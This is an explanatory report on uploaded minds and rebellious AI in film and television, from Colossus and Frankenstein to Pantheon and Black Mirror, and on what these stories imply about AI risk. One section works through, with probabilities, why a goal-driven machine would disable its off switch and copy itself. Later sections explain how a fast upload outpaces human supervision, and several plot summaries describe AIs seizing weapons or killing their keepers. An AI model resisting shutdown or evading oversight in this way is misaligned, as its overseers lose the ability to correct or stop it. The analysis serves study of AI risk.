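# Uploaded minds and rebellious AI in film and television, and their effect on beliefs about AI risk

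## What these stories are and the terms used to discuss them

For about a century, film and television have told stories about artificial minds that turn on their makers. Some are human minds copied into a computer, and others are machines that engineers built from scratch.

In *Transcendence* (2014), Will Caster is a dying AI researcher whose wife and friend copy his mind onto a computer. His wife then connects the copy to the internet. The copy makes a fortune on the markets, builds an underground laboratory in a desert town and begins to control the injured people it heals. The friend and the US government then set out to destroy it with a virus.

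In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the US government gives control of its nuclear missiles to Colossus, a computer built for defence, so that human error can't start a war. Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart called Guardian and links up with it, and the two machines use the missiles to force everyone to obey them. They reason that a world under their rule will have no wars.

In both films people make a mind and own the equipment it runs on, then find they can no longer control it. In *Colossus*, the Americans give up their ability to shut the computer down when they seal it inside a mountain so that no enemy can tamper with it.

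### Uploads, emulations and built AI

An uploaded mind, or upload, is a program that runs a copy of a particular person's mind, taken from their brain. In computing, uploading a file means sending it to a remote machine. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Upload* entry, science fiction writers adopted the word to mean copying or transferring a personality into conscious software.

Whole brain emulation is the procedure researchers have proposed for uploading a mind. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes the basic idea as scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original when run on suitable hardware. The report distinguishes between a brain emulator, which models a brain's states and activity; a mind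 emulation, which is accurate enough to produce the effects of having a mind; and a person emulation, which reproduces one particular mind. Screenwriters nearly always assume a person emulation.

"Emulation" has a stricter meaning here than "simulation". A simulation matches what a system does, while an emulation also matches how the system does it. Sandberg and Bostrom put this in symbols. Suppose a system has a state $x(t)$ that changes by a rule $f$ in response to inputs $I$, and produces outputs by a rule $g$:

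$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

A second system, with its own state $X(t)$ and its own rules $F$ and $G$, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if $F = f$ as well, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A copy of a brain would probably fail the strict test, because brain activity is likely to be chaotic and tiny differences at the start would grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that the copy stay within the range expected of the original if it were subject to the same noise.

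The distinction matters for deciding what counts as an upload. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large language model (the kind of program behind current chatbots) trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up, whereas a true emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

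The plots also rely heavily, but tacitly, on another part of the proposal, Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis that nobody needs to understand a brain in order to emulate it. It would be enough to have a database of the brain's parts and connections, and the local rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. If they are right, a company could own and run a mind without knowing why it thinks what it thinks.

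Nobody is close to uploading a human being. Zanichelli and colleagues report complete wiring diagrams only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have mapped at the level of single synapses (the junctions between nerve cells) is about one cubic millimetre, and people had fully checked only 104 of its neurons. The word "upload" is nevertheless already used for work that falls short of one. According to the brain-emulation organisation Carboncopies, the chief executive of Eon Systems seemingly confirmed on X in early March 2026 that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, and the claim drew millions of views. *The digital sphinx*, a paper written to rebut the claim, describes a deliberately absurd model that joins a worm's brain to a fly's body. After training by trial and error, this model also produced convincing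 fly behaviour, so a lifelike demonstration is weak evidence of an upload.

Built AI, by contrast, means an artificial mind that people designed or trained rather than copied from a person. The term covers both the fictional Colossus and today's language models. Respondents to an expert survey, *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), expected built AI to arrive before whole brain emulation. They noted that machine-learning systems already exist, and thought that emulations, if anyone ever makes them, would probably come in the distant future or after artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human mental work). Some thought AI could speed up the arrival of emulation.

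Misalignment is the usual term for a built AI pursuing goals, or behaving in ways, that its makers did not intend. The term implies neither malice nor consciousness. Colossus is a clear example because it prevents war, as its makers asked, but in a way they did not intend.

### Why a machine might resist shutdown

In many of these plots, the machine starts killing when someone tries to shut it down. The usual explanation on screen is that it has become conscious and wants to live. But a machine with no wish to live could also resist shutdown, because being shut down would stop it from achieving its goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later named the general pattern "instrumental convergence," meaning that very different final goals can give a system reasons to take the same intermediate steps.

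Suppose a machine's only goal is to finish a job, and it always picks the action that makes success most likely. It has a 90% chance of finishing if it keeps running and no chance if it is switched off, and there is a 10% chance that its operators will switch it off before it finishes. Its chance of success is 81% if it leaves the switch alone and 90% if it can disable the switch without otherwise affecting the job, so it disables the switch.

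More generally, let $p$ be the chance of success while running, $q$ the chance of success after shutdown, $s$ the chance that the operators shut the machine down, and $c$ the chance of success that it loses by interfering (through wasted effort, say, or because the operators catch it). Leaving the switch alone yields $(1-s)p + sq$. Disabling it yields $p - c$. Interference comes out ahead whenever

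$$s(p - q) > c$$

That inequality does not depend on the goal, so it is the same whether the machine's job is preventing wars or sorting parcels. The same reasoning applies if the operators want to rewrite the machine's goal, because a machine with a new goal will not complete the old one. This reasoning also gives the machine a reason to make spare copies of itself.

The argument that a machine would resist shutdown depends on several conditions, and screenwriters tend to assume all of them. The machine has to choose its actions by their expected results, know that the off switch exists, and be able to do something about it. Shutdown also has to interfere with its goal, which it wouldn't if the machine had already finished its job. The conclusion also doesn't follow for a machine that is unsure what its makers want and treats their attempt to switch it off as evidence that it has made a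 mistake, because letting them do so may serve its goal better. The argument therefore supports the claim that machines with a wide range of goals may have reason to resist, but it doesn't show that any particular machine will resist or succeed.

### From *Frankenstein* to uploading on screen

The older stories have no computers, but they already contain most of the later plot. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) opens with a line from Milton in which Adam complains to God: "Did I request thee, Maker, from my clay". Later stories inherited the grievance that turns the creature against Victor Frankenstein, who made him and then abandoned him. They also inherited Victor's fear of copying. He refuses to make the creature a mate because the pair might breed a race that threatens humanity.

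A century later, the Czech writer Karel Čapek made the artificial creature a factory product in his play *R.U.R. Rossum's Universal Robots*. The factory's manager explains that making artificial workers "is the same thing as to manufacture gasoline motors", so a worker doesn't need to feel happiness or learn the piano. The play introduced the word "robot", from a Slavonic word for forced labour. Čapek's Robots are made of something like living flesh and have no metal parts. They kill nearly everyone, and during the revolt they lose the secret of making more Robots. A Seton Hill University page on the play dates the writing to 1920, the Prague premiere to early 1921 and the New York production to 1922. It also records Čapek's irritation with critics who focused on the machines, when he had been "much more interested in men than in Robots". Much of the later screen drama should be read the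 same way, since stories about rebellious workers are often about work.

In Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927), the ruler of a city has an inventor make his robot look like Maria, a woman the workers trust. The robot then incites the workers to wreck the machines that keep their own homes from flooding. It is an early screen example of a machine that passes for a particular living person, but it is not an uploaded mind, because the inventor copies only Maria's appearance. The robot does this damage on human orders, and the inventor has his own grudge against the ruler.

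Magazine writers of the same period made the rebellion routine. SF Encyclopedia's *Computers* entry notes a "distinct tendency" among the artificial brains of the early pulps to go mad and turn on their creators, with examples from 1926 and 1930. Film caught up once real computers had become familiar as large, expensive machines that governments owned:

- *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) gave the computer a calm voice and control of the air supply.
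- *Colossus* (1970), from a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, gave it the nuclear arsenal and a second computer to conspire with.
- *Westworld* (1973) moved the trouble to a company's theme park, where the robots are there to entertain paying guests.
- *WarGames* (1983) dropped the rebellion. Its military computer nearly starts a nuclear war because it is playing a game to win and does not distinguish the game from the real thing.
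- *The Terminator* (1984) combined a defence network with a war of extermination.

Uploading has a separate history and reached the screen late. Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea to the scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined people gradually replacing their brains with artificial parts. SF Encyclopedia lists an early story, "Ghost" (1943) by Henry Kuttner and C. L. Moore, in which a suicidal man's despair imprints itself on a supercomputer. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), a city's central computer stores the inhabitants' minds and repeatedly puts them into new bodies. In 1969 Frederik Pohl wrote about a character who encodes himself as a program, and in the years after Vernor Vinge's *True Names* (1981) uploading became almost a cliché in print.

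The first film in the encyclopedia's entry is *Tron* (1982), where a laser takes a programmer apart and puts him inside a computer. According to the entry, the film evades the issue because the process is reversible and he walks out again at the end. This removes the hard part of the subject, a copy that somebody else can keep. Later works include such a copy, among them *Transcendence* and the animated series *Pantheon* (2022–2023), in which a technology company secretly keeps a dead engineer's upload working.

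### What uploads and built AI have in common, and where they part

Stories about uploaded minds and stories about rebellious AI have merged, and there are practical reasons to treat them as one subject. Both kinds of mind are software, so whoever controls the computer can copy, pause, delete or restore them to an earlier state. Sandberg and Bostrom expected copyable brains to have immense economic effects for this reason, and they also saw the appeal of having a back-up for the person being copied. Both kinds of mind could also run very fast. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips run through billions of cycles in that time, so with enough hardware an upload could in theory live through an hour while its owner lived through a second. At that speed, almost ten years would pass for the upload between an owner's daily checks.

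Uploaded minds and built AIs differ in where their motives come from. An upload begins with a human being's memories, attachments and fears. It already knows what death is, so it can dislike being switched off without reasoning that shutdown would make it less likely to achieve its goals. A built AI's motives come from its design or training and may not resemble human ones. The term "misalignment" therefore fits uploads rather poorly. Most people would call an uploaded engineer's refusal to work for a company a strike, even though the company did not intend that behavior.

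Some people hope that this human starting point will make uploads safer. Zanichelli and colleagues list, among the reasons for pursuing brain emulation, that it could produce AI whose architecture resembles our own and whose behaviour might be easier to align with human values. Upload stories offer a fair objection, within the limits of fiction, because human motives include ambition and revenge, and a person who can copy and edit himself may not stay recognisable for long. Justina Robson's novel *Silver Screen* (1999) goes further by making its upload an uneasy mixture of fixed human memories and an alien machine intelligence that keeps changing, which would put it somewhere between the two categories.

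### Which works are in view

This report covers films and television dramas, most of them in English, and mentions novels and plays only as precursors. The omissions include most Japanese animation and Soviet films such as *Teens in the Universe* (1974), in which robots wipe out a planet's people by "improving" them. The works included either introduced a plot device that others reused or appear often in research on audiences. Researchers in that field study, among other things, whether long exposure to repeated portrayals shifts viewers' beliefs (cultivation) and whether absorption in a single story lowers their resistance to what it implies (narrative transportation). This selection favours famous titles, and hostile machines over friendly ones like the robot in *WALL-E* (2008), so it doesn't show how common hostile AI is on screen.

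## How a person becomes a program on screen

The animated series *Pantheon* shows the uploading procedure in unusual detail. Craig Silverstein created it from short stories by Ken Liu, a former Microsoft software engineer. AMC+ released the first eight episodes in 2022 and then cancelled the series. The other eight came out on Amazon Prime Video in 2023, at first only in Australia and New Zealand.

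In the story, the technology company Logorhythms and its Indian rival, Alliance Telecom, have each secretly learned to scan a brain and run the result as software. The characters call such a program an "uploaded intelligence", or UI. Maddie Kim, a teenager whose father David died two years earlier, starts getting messages written entirely in emojis. They come from David, who is running on Logorhythms' servers.

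### Why anyone goes through with it

David was terminally ill. Doctors had given him four weeks to live, and his wife Ellen objected that the procedure would be suicide (Lock, 2022, *'Pantheon' Season 1, Episode 2 Recap*). Laurie Lowell, the first successful upload, was in a coma after a car crash. Vinod Chanda, an engineer at Alliance, did not consent to the procedure. His boss found out that he had been talking to a competitor, kidnapped him and had him scanned.

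Audiences more easily accept a character's decision to upload when the character is ill, because a person with a month to live gives up very little. Liu told Eric Molinsky, host of the podcast *Imaginary Worlds*, that the first real volunteers would also be people near death who felt they had nothing to lose, and that many others would refuse. Neither Liu nor Silverstein would want to go first.

In the comedy series *Upload* (2020–2025), Nathan Brown, a young programmer, is hurt when his self-driving car crashes, and at the hospital his rich girlfriend talks him into uploading. In *Alien: Earth* (2025), the Prodigy corporation picks dying children because its scientists think adult minds are too rigid to survive the transfer. The children agree, though they may be too young to give meaningful consent. In *Altered Carbon* (2018–2020), which Netflix adapted from a novel by Richard K. Morgan,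 people routinely get a storage implant in infancy, before they can decide for themselves.

### The scan and the body

In *Pantheon*, a laser reads the brain layer by layer, destroying each one as it goes. The student reviewer in The Observer's *Pantheon* (2025) notes that the person's natural body dies too. Viewers watch the laser take Chanda's brain apart while he is conscious. Silverstein told Molinsky that he hadn't really understood what a destructive scan would involve until his team was writing and storyboarding it. He decided to show it anyway because "this is the truth".

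The destruction is also convenient for the writers because nobody can be alive in a body and running on a server at the same time, so Ellen never has to choose between a living husband and an uploaded one. But in an extract from Liu's fiction on the University of Oxford's *Narrative Futures* (2020) podcast, governments scramble to decide whether a company's first uploads were legally murders, since each left a lifeless body behind.

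The scan in the series *Upload* is just as destructive, but it is played for laughs, with a machine that obliterates Nathan's head in seconds. *Altered Carbon* has no separate scan. A small device at the top of the spine, called a cortical stack, records the mind continuously. If a body, or "sleeve", dies, its owner can wait in storage for another one, and death is final only if somebody destroys the stack and there is no back-up. *Alien: Earth* has the vaguest mechanism of the four. A child lies down beside an adult-looking synthetic body, and the child's mind ends up inside it. The story then leaves out the old bodies until the children find their own graves.

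### Waking up on someone else's computer

Chanda wakes to what seems to be an ordinary working day, with no memory of the surgery. According to *Reign of Winter*, The Review Geek's recap of the third episode, he writes 80 pages in 12 seconds, which he experiences as 12 days. A day has 86,400 seconds, so he is running 86,400 times faster than his boss. He learns what has happened only when another figure in the simulation turns him towards a monitor showing footage of his operation.

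David wakes more gradually. Logorhythms wanted his engineering skill without the rest of him. According to Freethink's *Pantheon creator Craig Silverstein on uploading our brains to the internet*, the companies at first switch on only the analytical parts of a brain, and they routinely wipe the upload's memory. Lock reports that progress stalled until Logorhythms added the emotional parts. David then became more productive, but he also began to remember, and he contacted his daughter. In Liu's original story, David has to use emojis because the company deliberately left out the language-processing parts, hoping that what remained wouldn't amount to a person.

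Silverstein told Freethink that this part of the plot came from a study which found that master chess players' emotional centres were active during play. That is weak support. To copy a man's skill without the rest of his mind, engineers would need to know which circuits do what. Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis, which makes uploading seem feasible, is that a whole brain could be copied without that knowledge. A company that could make the partial copy would therefore understand brains far better than one that could only copy them whole.

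An upload also needs somewhere to live. Herring observes in *What happens when tech outpaces ethics?* that the uploads in *Pantheon* sometimes can't function without an image of their old body. Their relatives visit them through VR headsets. Later in the series, the uploads have to slow their speech for humans to follow.

In the series *Upload*, customers pay for their afterlife. Nathan wakes up in Lakeview, a digital resort run by the company Horizen. His girlfriend controls his account because she pays for it, and residents on the cheapest plan get two gigabytes of data a month and freeze when it runs out. *Altered Carbon* and *Alien: Earth* return the mind to the physical world, so bodies are the scarce resource. The rich in *Altered Carbon* keep clones of themselves and back up their minds to remote storage, while poorer people take whatever body they can get.

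In each of these stories someone else has a claim on the uploaded person's mind or body. When Ellen goes to Logorhythms to demand her husband's data, the chief executive, Julius Pope, tells her that David's mind is the company's intellectual property. Prodigy similarly regards the children's synthetic bodies as its property. In *Altered Carbon* the hero, Takeshi Kovacs, wakes up in a body leased by a wealthy man, who has been restored from a back-up after being murdered and hires Kovacs to solve the case. The man doesn't remember the murder, because his mind is backed up every 48 hours and he died before the next back-up.

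### How real proposals differ

Researchers who want to emulate a brain would also destroy it, at least with present methods. Their procedure has five main stages:

1. Preserve the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically after death so that its structure doesn't decay. A conscious patient like Chanda has no place in this.
2. Scan it. They cut the brain into slices, often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph them with electron microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues put the storage needed at about one exabyte (a million terabytes) for a mouse brain and 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes for a human one.
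3. Reconstruct the wiring. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The cost has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first roundworm map to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 each, the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.
4. Simulate it. Programmers turn the map into a running model. For a mouse, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this takes one to two terabytes of memory, when a leading AI chip has 0.288.
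5. Validate the result. Researchers compare the model's activity with recordings they kept back while building it, and put the model in a simulated or robotic body to see whether it behaves like the animal.

Screenwriters show the scan and the running program but mostly skip preservation, reconstruction and validation. In *Pantheon*, the uploaded person is there as soon as the laser finishes scanning. Leaving out reconstruction is understandable, because correcting tracing errors would be dull to watch, but reconstruction is most of the work.

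The plots also leave out the need to record the brain at work before the patient dies. Zanichelli and colleagues want these recordings because a wiring diagram shows which neurons connect to which but isn't enough to determine how they behave, and electron microscopy captures very little of the molecular detail that would help. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. The closest is about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish. In mice the figure is around a million neurons, or 1% of the brain, and physical limits may prevent anyone from ever recording a whole mammalian brain this way. Researchers would then have to infer how the neurons behave from their structure, which they can't yet do, so even a perfect version of the laser might not collect enough information. The laser also destroys Chanda's brain activity as it reads, so the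 need to record that activity wouldn't easily explain why he has to stay awake.

Logorhythms tests its uploads in a loose sense, by how much work they complete. That test can't distinguish an emulation of David from a program that merely imitates his work. Real researchers have a similar problem. Brown, a doctoral student in the neuroscientist Ed Boyden's laboratory at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that there is no scientific consensus on what "good enough" means for a model of a brain. Some researchers think recordings of brain activity would suffice, while others insist on biophysical accuracy. The dispute over the supposedly uploaded fruit fly was also about validation.

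In late 2025, models of the roundworm reproduced some basic behaviours, and whole-brain models of the fruit fly predicted how neurons respond in circuits for feeding and grooming. Researchers had mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and were aiming for ten cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of the mouse brain. The one-cubic-millimetre human sample is 0.00007% of a human brain. Some groups had run simulations approaching the human brain in scale, but with simplified neurons and mostly to show that the computers could handle the load. Simulating a mammal's brain in real time still strains the hardware, so running one 86,400 times faster is a long way off. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

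In *Pantheon*, Maddie gets the files of her father, David, from Logorhythms and transfers them to her own computer, which is more plausible than it looks. The raw images of a human brain would never fit, but a running model is far smaller than the scan it is built from. For a mouse, the model takes one or two terabytes and the scan takes a million. A human brain has about a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse's, so an equally simple model of David might need a few thousand terabytes. That is still too much for Maddie's computer, and in a later episode the family's allies buy servers and put them in the basement.

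### One scan, run twice

Suppose a better scanner does no damage. A clinic scans Anna at noon, and she goes home. That afternoon the clinic starts two programs from her scan, each on a separate computer. Both programs remember walking into the clinic, and both believe they are Anna.

On a bodily view, a person is a living body, or at least a living brain. Anna is therefore the woman who went home, and the programs are two new minds with her memories. If the scan had killed her, she would not have survived as any of the copies the clinic ran. Liu, who has some sympathy with this view, told Molinsky that he doesn't think a brain alone would be the whole human being, partly because the microbes in our guts affect our moods and thinking. Herring similarly cites the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that consciousness is inseparable from how we move and perceive. These points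 give us reason to expect a bodiless copy to feel and act differently from the original, but they don't show that it couldn't be the same person. People survive large changes to their bodies, and a good enough emulation could include a simulated gut.

On a psychological-continuity view, a later person is Anna if an unbroken chain of memories, intentions and character connects them, and if the earlier mental states caused the later ones in the right way. The woman at home qualifies. If copying counts as the right kind of cause, so do both programs, and that leads to a contradiction. Call Anna before the scan $A$ and the two programs $U_1$ and $U_2$. Identity is transitive, so

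$$U_1 = A \ \text{ and } \ U_2 = A \quad \Rightarrow \quad U_1 = U_2$$

But $U_1$ and $U_2$ are not the same person, so they can't both be Anna. By evening one may have heard bad news that the other hasn't, and the clinic can delete one and leave the other running.

Philosophers who favor the psychological view have tried several repairs. One is to say that a person survives only if there is a single continuer. On that rule, Anna stopped existing when the clinic started the programs, although the woman at home noticed nothing. Robert Nozick, in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), proposed that the closest continuer is the person. That would presumably be the woman at home, but if she had died during the scan, $U_1$, running alone, could have been Anna. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity isn't what matters. On his view, Anna should care that somebody continues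 her psychology, and after the scan three people do. Parfit's view implies that painlessly killing the woman at home would then be a much smaller loss to her than it seems, while the bodily view implies that Anna would die.

Viewers of *Pantheon* rarely have to choose between a person and their upload, because the destructive scan leaves only the upload. Daniel Dae Kim voices David both before and after the upload, and the animators give him the same face. The second episode moves from memories of David with his family to his voice on the telephone, greeting his daughter.

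The script also includes the view that an upload is not the same person. A wife whose dying husband is considering the procedure tells him: "But not your touch, your laugh, your hug. It'll never be you!" Freethink says David's family quickly get over his lack of a body, but that fits Maddie much better than her mother, Ellen. PopMatters describes Ellen as refusing to accept the upload and regarding David as dead. She first asks the company to delete him, and when she finally talks to him, they agree to be friends, not husband and wife. But the audience already knows the voice and face of the upload she objects to.

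Readers of prose are under less pressure to accept an upload as the original person. Molinsky broadcast extracts from Liu's story "Staying Behind", in which a father has his dying wife uploaded against her wishes. Their children later get a rapturous email from her, and the narrator decides that it isn't from their mother. Readers have only the email and the narrator's opinion to go on. On screen, the actress who had played the mother would probably have to read the email aloud, which would remove much of the doubt.

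*Altered Carbon* supports the psychological view by changing actors. Three main actors (Will Yun Lee, Joel Kinnaman and Anthony Mackie) play Kovacs in different bodies, and viewers keep track of him through his name, flashbacks and narration. *Alien: Earth* also changes actors when a sick girl gets a new body, which the adult Sydney Chandler plays with a child's manners. The series *Upload* eventually includes a real duplicate. One Nathan is living in a physical body when the company restores another from a back-up. Robbie Amell plays both, and the third season ends without revealing which one the company has deleted. The cliffhanger works only if viewers care which Nathan survives, and someone who fully accepted Parfit's view would care less than most.

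It is unclear how much casting changes viewers' beliefs. A simple experiment could test this by showing two groups the same scene, with the original actor playing the upload for one group and an unfamiliar actor for the other.

### Cave on stories of digital immortality

In a chapter of the collection *AI Narratives* (2020), the Cambridge philosopher Stephen Cave treats uploading as a recent version of the very old hope of escaping death. In nonfiction, advocates such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil present it as an achievement that technology will deliver. He argues that science fiction writers have been more critical and have worked through philosophical problems that the advocates pass over, including whether the copy would be the same person.

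*Pantheon* partly supports his view. Silverstein confirmed to Molinsky that Kurzweil was an inspiration for Stephen Holstrom, the founder of Logorhythms, who promises "a world without death" and turns out to be a villain. The series also shows the laser, which someone selling uploading would leave out.

But the argument suits novels better than film and television. A novelist can leave the identity of a copy open for 300 pages, whereas a director has to cast somebody, and the usual choice supports the advocates' case. Silverstein also wanted to show the appeal of uploading, with the wish fulfilment of getting a family member back as well as the horror. He described the tone to his writers as "Rainbow Mirror", a joke about the gloomier *Black Mirror*. Cave's argument is also open to a philosophical objection: if Parfit is right, asking whether the upload is "really" David gives too much weight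 to identity, and advocates who hurry past the question are less mistaken than the novelists suggest. Silverstein told Molinsky he had expected to learn from writing the series whether he would upload himself, but he still didn't know.

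## Why uploaded people turn on those who made them

Most stories about a rebellious upload follow roughly the same course. A company owns the upload and makes it work, or somebody with access to the controls makes it suffer. It discovers what it is, usually because a memory comes back or another upload tells it. Then it realises it thinks faster than its keepers, or can reach more machines than they can guard, and escapes or attacks them. *Alien: Earth* covers nearly all of this in one season. The uploaded children find their graves, learn how little the adults can do to stop them, and finally lock up the people who run the company's island.

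Many writers give an upload only some of what it would need to rebel, and how much they give it largely decides what sort of story it is. An upload that can't reach anything outside its own computer can't rebel, however badly its owner treats it.

### Vinod Chanda's captivity and revolt

In *Pantheon*, Vinod Chanda supported uploaded labour before he was forced into it. *Character Biography*, rogue_wildcard's page on a fan site about Chanda, recounts the breakfast meeting that got him kidnapped, where he told a rival firm that uploads could become the new workforce while the rest of humanity retired. His boss Ajit Prasad, the head of Alliance Telecom, called him a traitor, according to Lock, and made him part of that workforce.

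Alliance keeps him working by restarting the same day and erasing his memory of it, so he can't notice the repetition or build up a grievance. The Review Geek notes that a phone call from his mother during the day makes him work harder. His keepers know he is human and use it to get more out of him, as Telltale TV's *Pantheon Season 1 Episode 3 Review* (2022) points out. Prasad had recruited his earlier test subjects, poor people from the Mumbai slums, in a similar way. They volunteered because Alliance promised to provide for their families, according to In Asian Spaces' *Emotion is important for creative problem solving* (2022).

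Alliance wrote off those earlier victims as failures, but they are still in the system and remember what happened to them. They help Chanda recover his memories, teach him what an upload can do, and get him out without alerting Prasad. *In Asian Spaces* guesses that one version of him stays behind doing the work, which would explain why nobody notices his escape.

Chanda then goes to Prasad's home, a tower full of connected devices. According to Lock's *Pantheon Season 1, Episode 4 Recap* (2022), he sends the staff away, scalds Prasad in the shower, traps his son in the rooftop pool and starts a petrol leak. The televisions show footage of Chanda's own operation. Prasad begs for mercy over the phone, but Chanda wants to watch him lose everything. A fire kills the whole family.

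He later explains himself to David Kim and Laurie Lowell, the two uploads who escaped from Logorhythms. According to Sanctuary's *Character Biography*, he killed Prasad to stop him doing this to anybody else, and killed the family out of spite. He had always struggled with his temper and used to box to control it, but without a body he had no way to let the anger out. Lock's *‘Pantheon’ Season 1, Episode 6 Recap* (2022) adds that long isolation had slowly driven him mad. Only the reason he gives for killing Prasad is strategic, and it is a weak defence, since he could have exposed Prasad instead.

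He has also sent the blueprints for uploading to intelligence agencies in the United States, Britain, Israel, China, Russia and Iran. Lock thinks he starts the resulting arms race unwittingly. Sanctuary describes a deliberate plan in which he picks governments that will target one another, so that each will upload its best people. He expects those people to break free as he did, and he wants to lead them to a virtual world he is building. The deliberate version seems more likely, because that world would be pointless without inhabitants. He also chooses secretive agencies because he thinks the public would exterminate uploads if it knew about them.

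That fear helps explain the end of the season better than his captivity does. When Laurie decides to tell the world about uploads, Chanda fires a missile at her servers, then threatens to launch another unless David surrenders. Bubbleblabber's *Pantheon “The Gods Will Not be Slain”* criticizes the show for changing his views within an episode and turning him into a stock villain. The criticism of the pacing is fair, but Chanda expects extermination, so he has a reason to silence Laurie. In the second season he changes sides again and dies fighting Stephen Holstrom, the uploaded founder of Logorhythms, who is planning a deadly pandemic.

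Logorhythms also wiped David's memory and confined him to a copy of his office. He goes back to his family, and his worst early abuse of power is to tamper with the electrics out of jealousy when Ellen, his wife, is on a date with another man. Similar captivity turned the other uploaded man into a murderer, and the writers attribute much of the difference to what the two men were like beforehand and whether anybody was waiting for them.

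### Captivity in *Black Mirror*

The uploads in the anthology series *Black Mirror* are mostly weaker than Chanda. In "White Christmas" (2014), a woman called Greta pays for a copy of her mind to run her house, because the copy knows her preferences. The copy wakes up believing she is Greta and refuses to work. Matt, who trains these copies, makes three weeks pass for her in a few seconds, with nothing to do and no sleep. When she still refuses, he gives her six months. After that she is desperate for a job. She gets control of household equipment much like what Chanda used to kill a family, but by then she no longer has the will to rebel.

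The prisoners in "USS Callister" (2017) also know that they are copies. Robert Daly, a games programmer, has used his colleagues' DNA to copy them into a private version of his company's game, though DNA couldn't really contain their memories. He plays a starship captain there and punishes the copies by removing their faces or turning them into monsters. The copy of a new employee, Nanette Cole, finds a way to contact the real Nanette and blackmails her into helping. The copies fly towards a software update that they expect to delete them, because they would rather be deleted than stay. They survive and reach the public game, while Daly is trapped in the private one as it shuts down.

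In the 2025 sequel, "USS Callister: Into Infinity", the copied crew are free but still in danger. They have no player accounts, so death in the game is permanent for them, and they rob other players for money. The company's chief executive wants them gone because they are evidence of illegal copying. At the centre of the game they find a copy of Daly, whom the executive has been using to build its worlds. Although he has been a captive worker himself, he tries to keep Nanette there with him.

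In "Black Museum" (2017), the upload never revolts. Clayton Leigh, a convicted murderer, signs away his digital self for his family's sake, as the slum volunteers do in *Pantheon*. After his execution, a showman displays him as a hologram and lets visitors electrocute him. The repeated shocks leave him barely able to respond. His daughter, who has an ordinary body, takes revenge for him.

"San Junipero" (2016) shows a benign case, in which old and dying people volunteer for an afterlife in a simulated seaside town. Nobody makes them work, and they can end it if they want to. Molinsky considers it one of the few uplifting episodes of *Black Mirror*, though still pretty dark. A company owns the servers here too, so the residents are as dependent on their hosts as Greta's copy is. The company treats them well enough that they have no reason to revolt, but they would be in serious trouble if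 that changed.

### What speed does to supervision and punishment

If an upload runs at $k$ times human speed, a calendar period $t$ lasts $kt$ for the upload. At 1,000 times human speed, one calendar day gives it 1,000 days of thought, or about 2.7 years. The table compares this speed with Chanda's at Alliance and with the speed at the end of "White Christmas", where police leave a suspect's copy running at 1,000 years a minute over Christmas.

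| Speed relative to a person | One second | An eight-hour night | One calendar day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 17 minutes | 11 months | 2.7 years |
| 86,400 times (Chanda) | 1 day | 79 years | 237 years |
| 526 million times ("White Christmas") | 17 years | 480,000 years | 1.44 million years |

Even the slowest of these makes ordinary supervision unworkable. An upload at 1,000 times human speed has 24,000 hours of experience a day. A person can review eight hours of it in an eight-hour shift, so following everything one upload does would take 3,000 people. If an operator needs 30 seconds to notice a problem and press a switch, the upload experiences more than eight hours in which to prepare.

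An upload's keepers have better options than watching it in real time. They can pause it, slow it down, keep it off the network, or have software or other uploads monitor it at its own speed. In "White Christmas" Matt controls the clock, so he can use the copy's speed against her. Speed also helps an upload less in the physical world. It doesn't make a missile arrive sooner, and if a signal takes a fifth of a second to cross the world and come back, an upload running at 1,000 times human speed experiences a wait of over three minutes for each reply.

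Supervisors can also fail for more ordinary reasons. In the Ken Liu story that *Pantheon* adapts, part of which is read on Molinsky's podcast, Logorhythms noticed odd network accesses by David, who was looking for his family. Nobody investigated them because he needed to look things up online to do his job.

Punishment is hard to measure for uploads. At 1,000 times human speed, an upload can serve a ten-year sentence in less than four calendar days. The victims might think that absurdly lenient, although the prisoner has lived through all ten years. Silverstein told Freethink that a life sentence has no clear length for someone who may never die, and wondered whether it should mean a human lifespan, 300 years or 1,000. In "White Christmas", the police can make a copy live through more than a million years by leaving the office for a day. Such a threat may make an upload obey while it is helpless,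 but would also give it a very strong reason to attack as soon as it could.

### Power without captivity in *Transcendence*

In *Transcendence*, Will Caster's wife Evelyn uploads him because she loves him, and connects him to the internet because he asks her to. Nobody enslaves him, and he continues with work he cared about when he was alive, curing disease and repairing the environment. Before the upload does anything, opponents of AI have murdered him and several other researchers.

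People fear what he can do to those he helps. Patients come to his laboratory to be cured and leave with machinery in their bodies that lets him control them. Evelyn is horrified when he speaks to her through one of them, apparently thinking she'd like him to have a body again, and when he monitors her body chemistry to find out how she feels.

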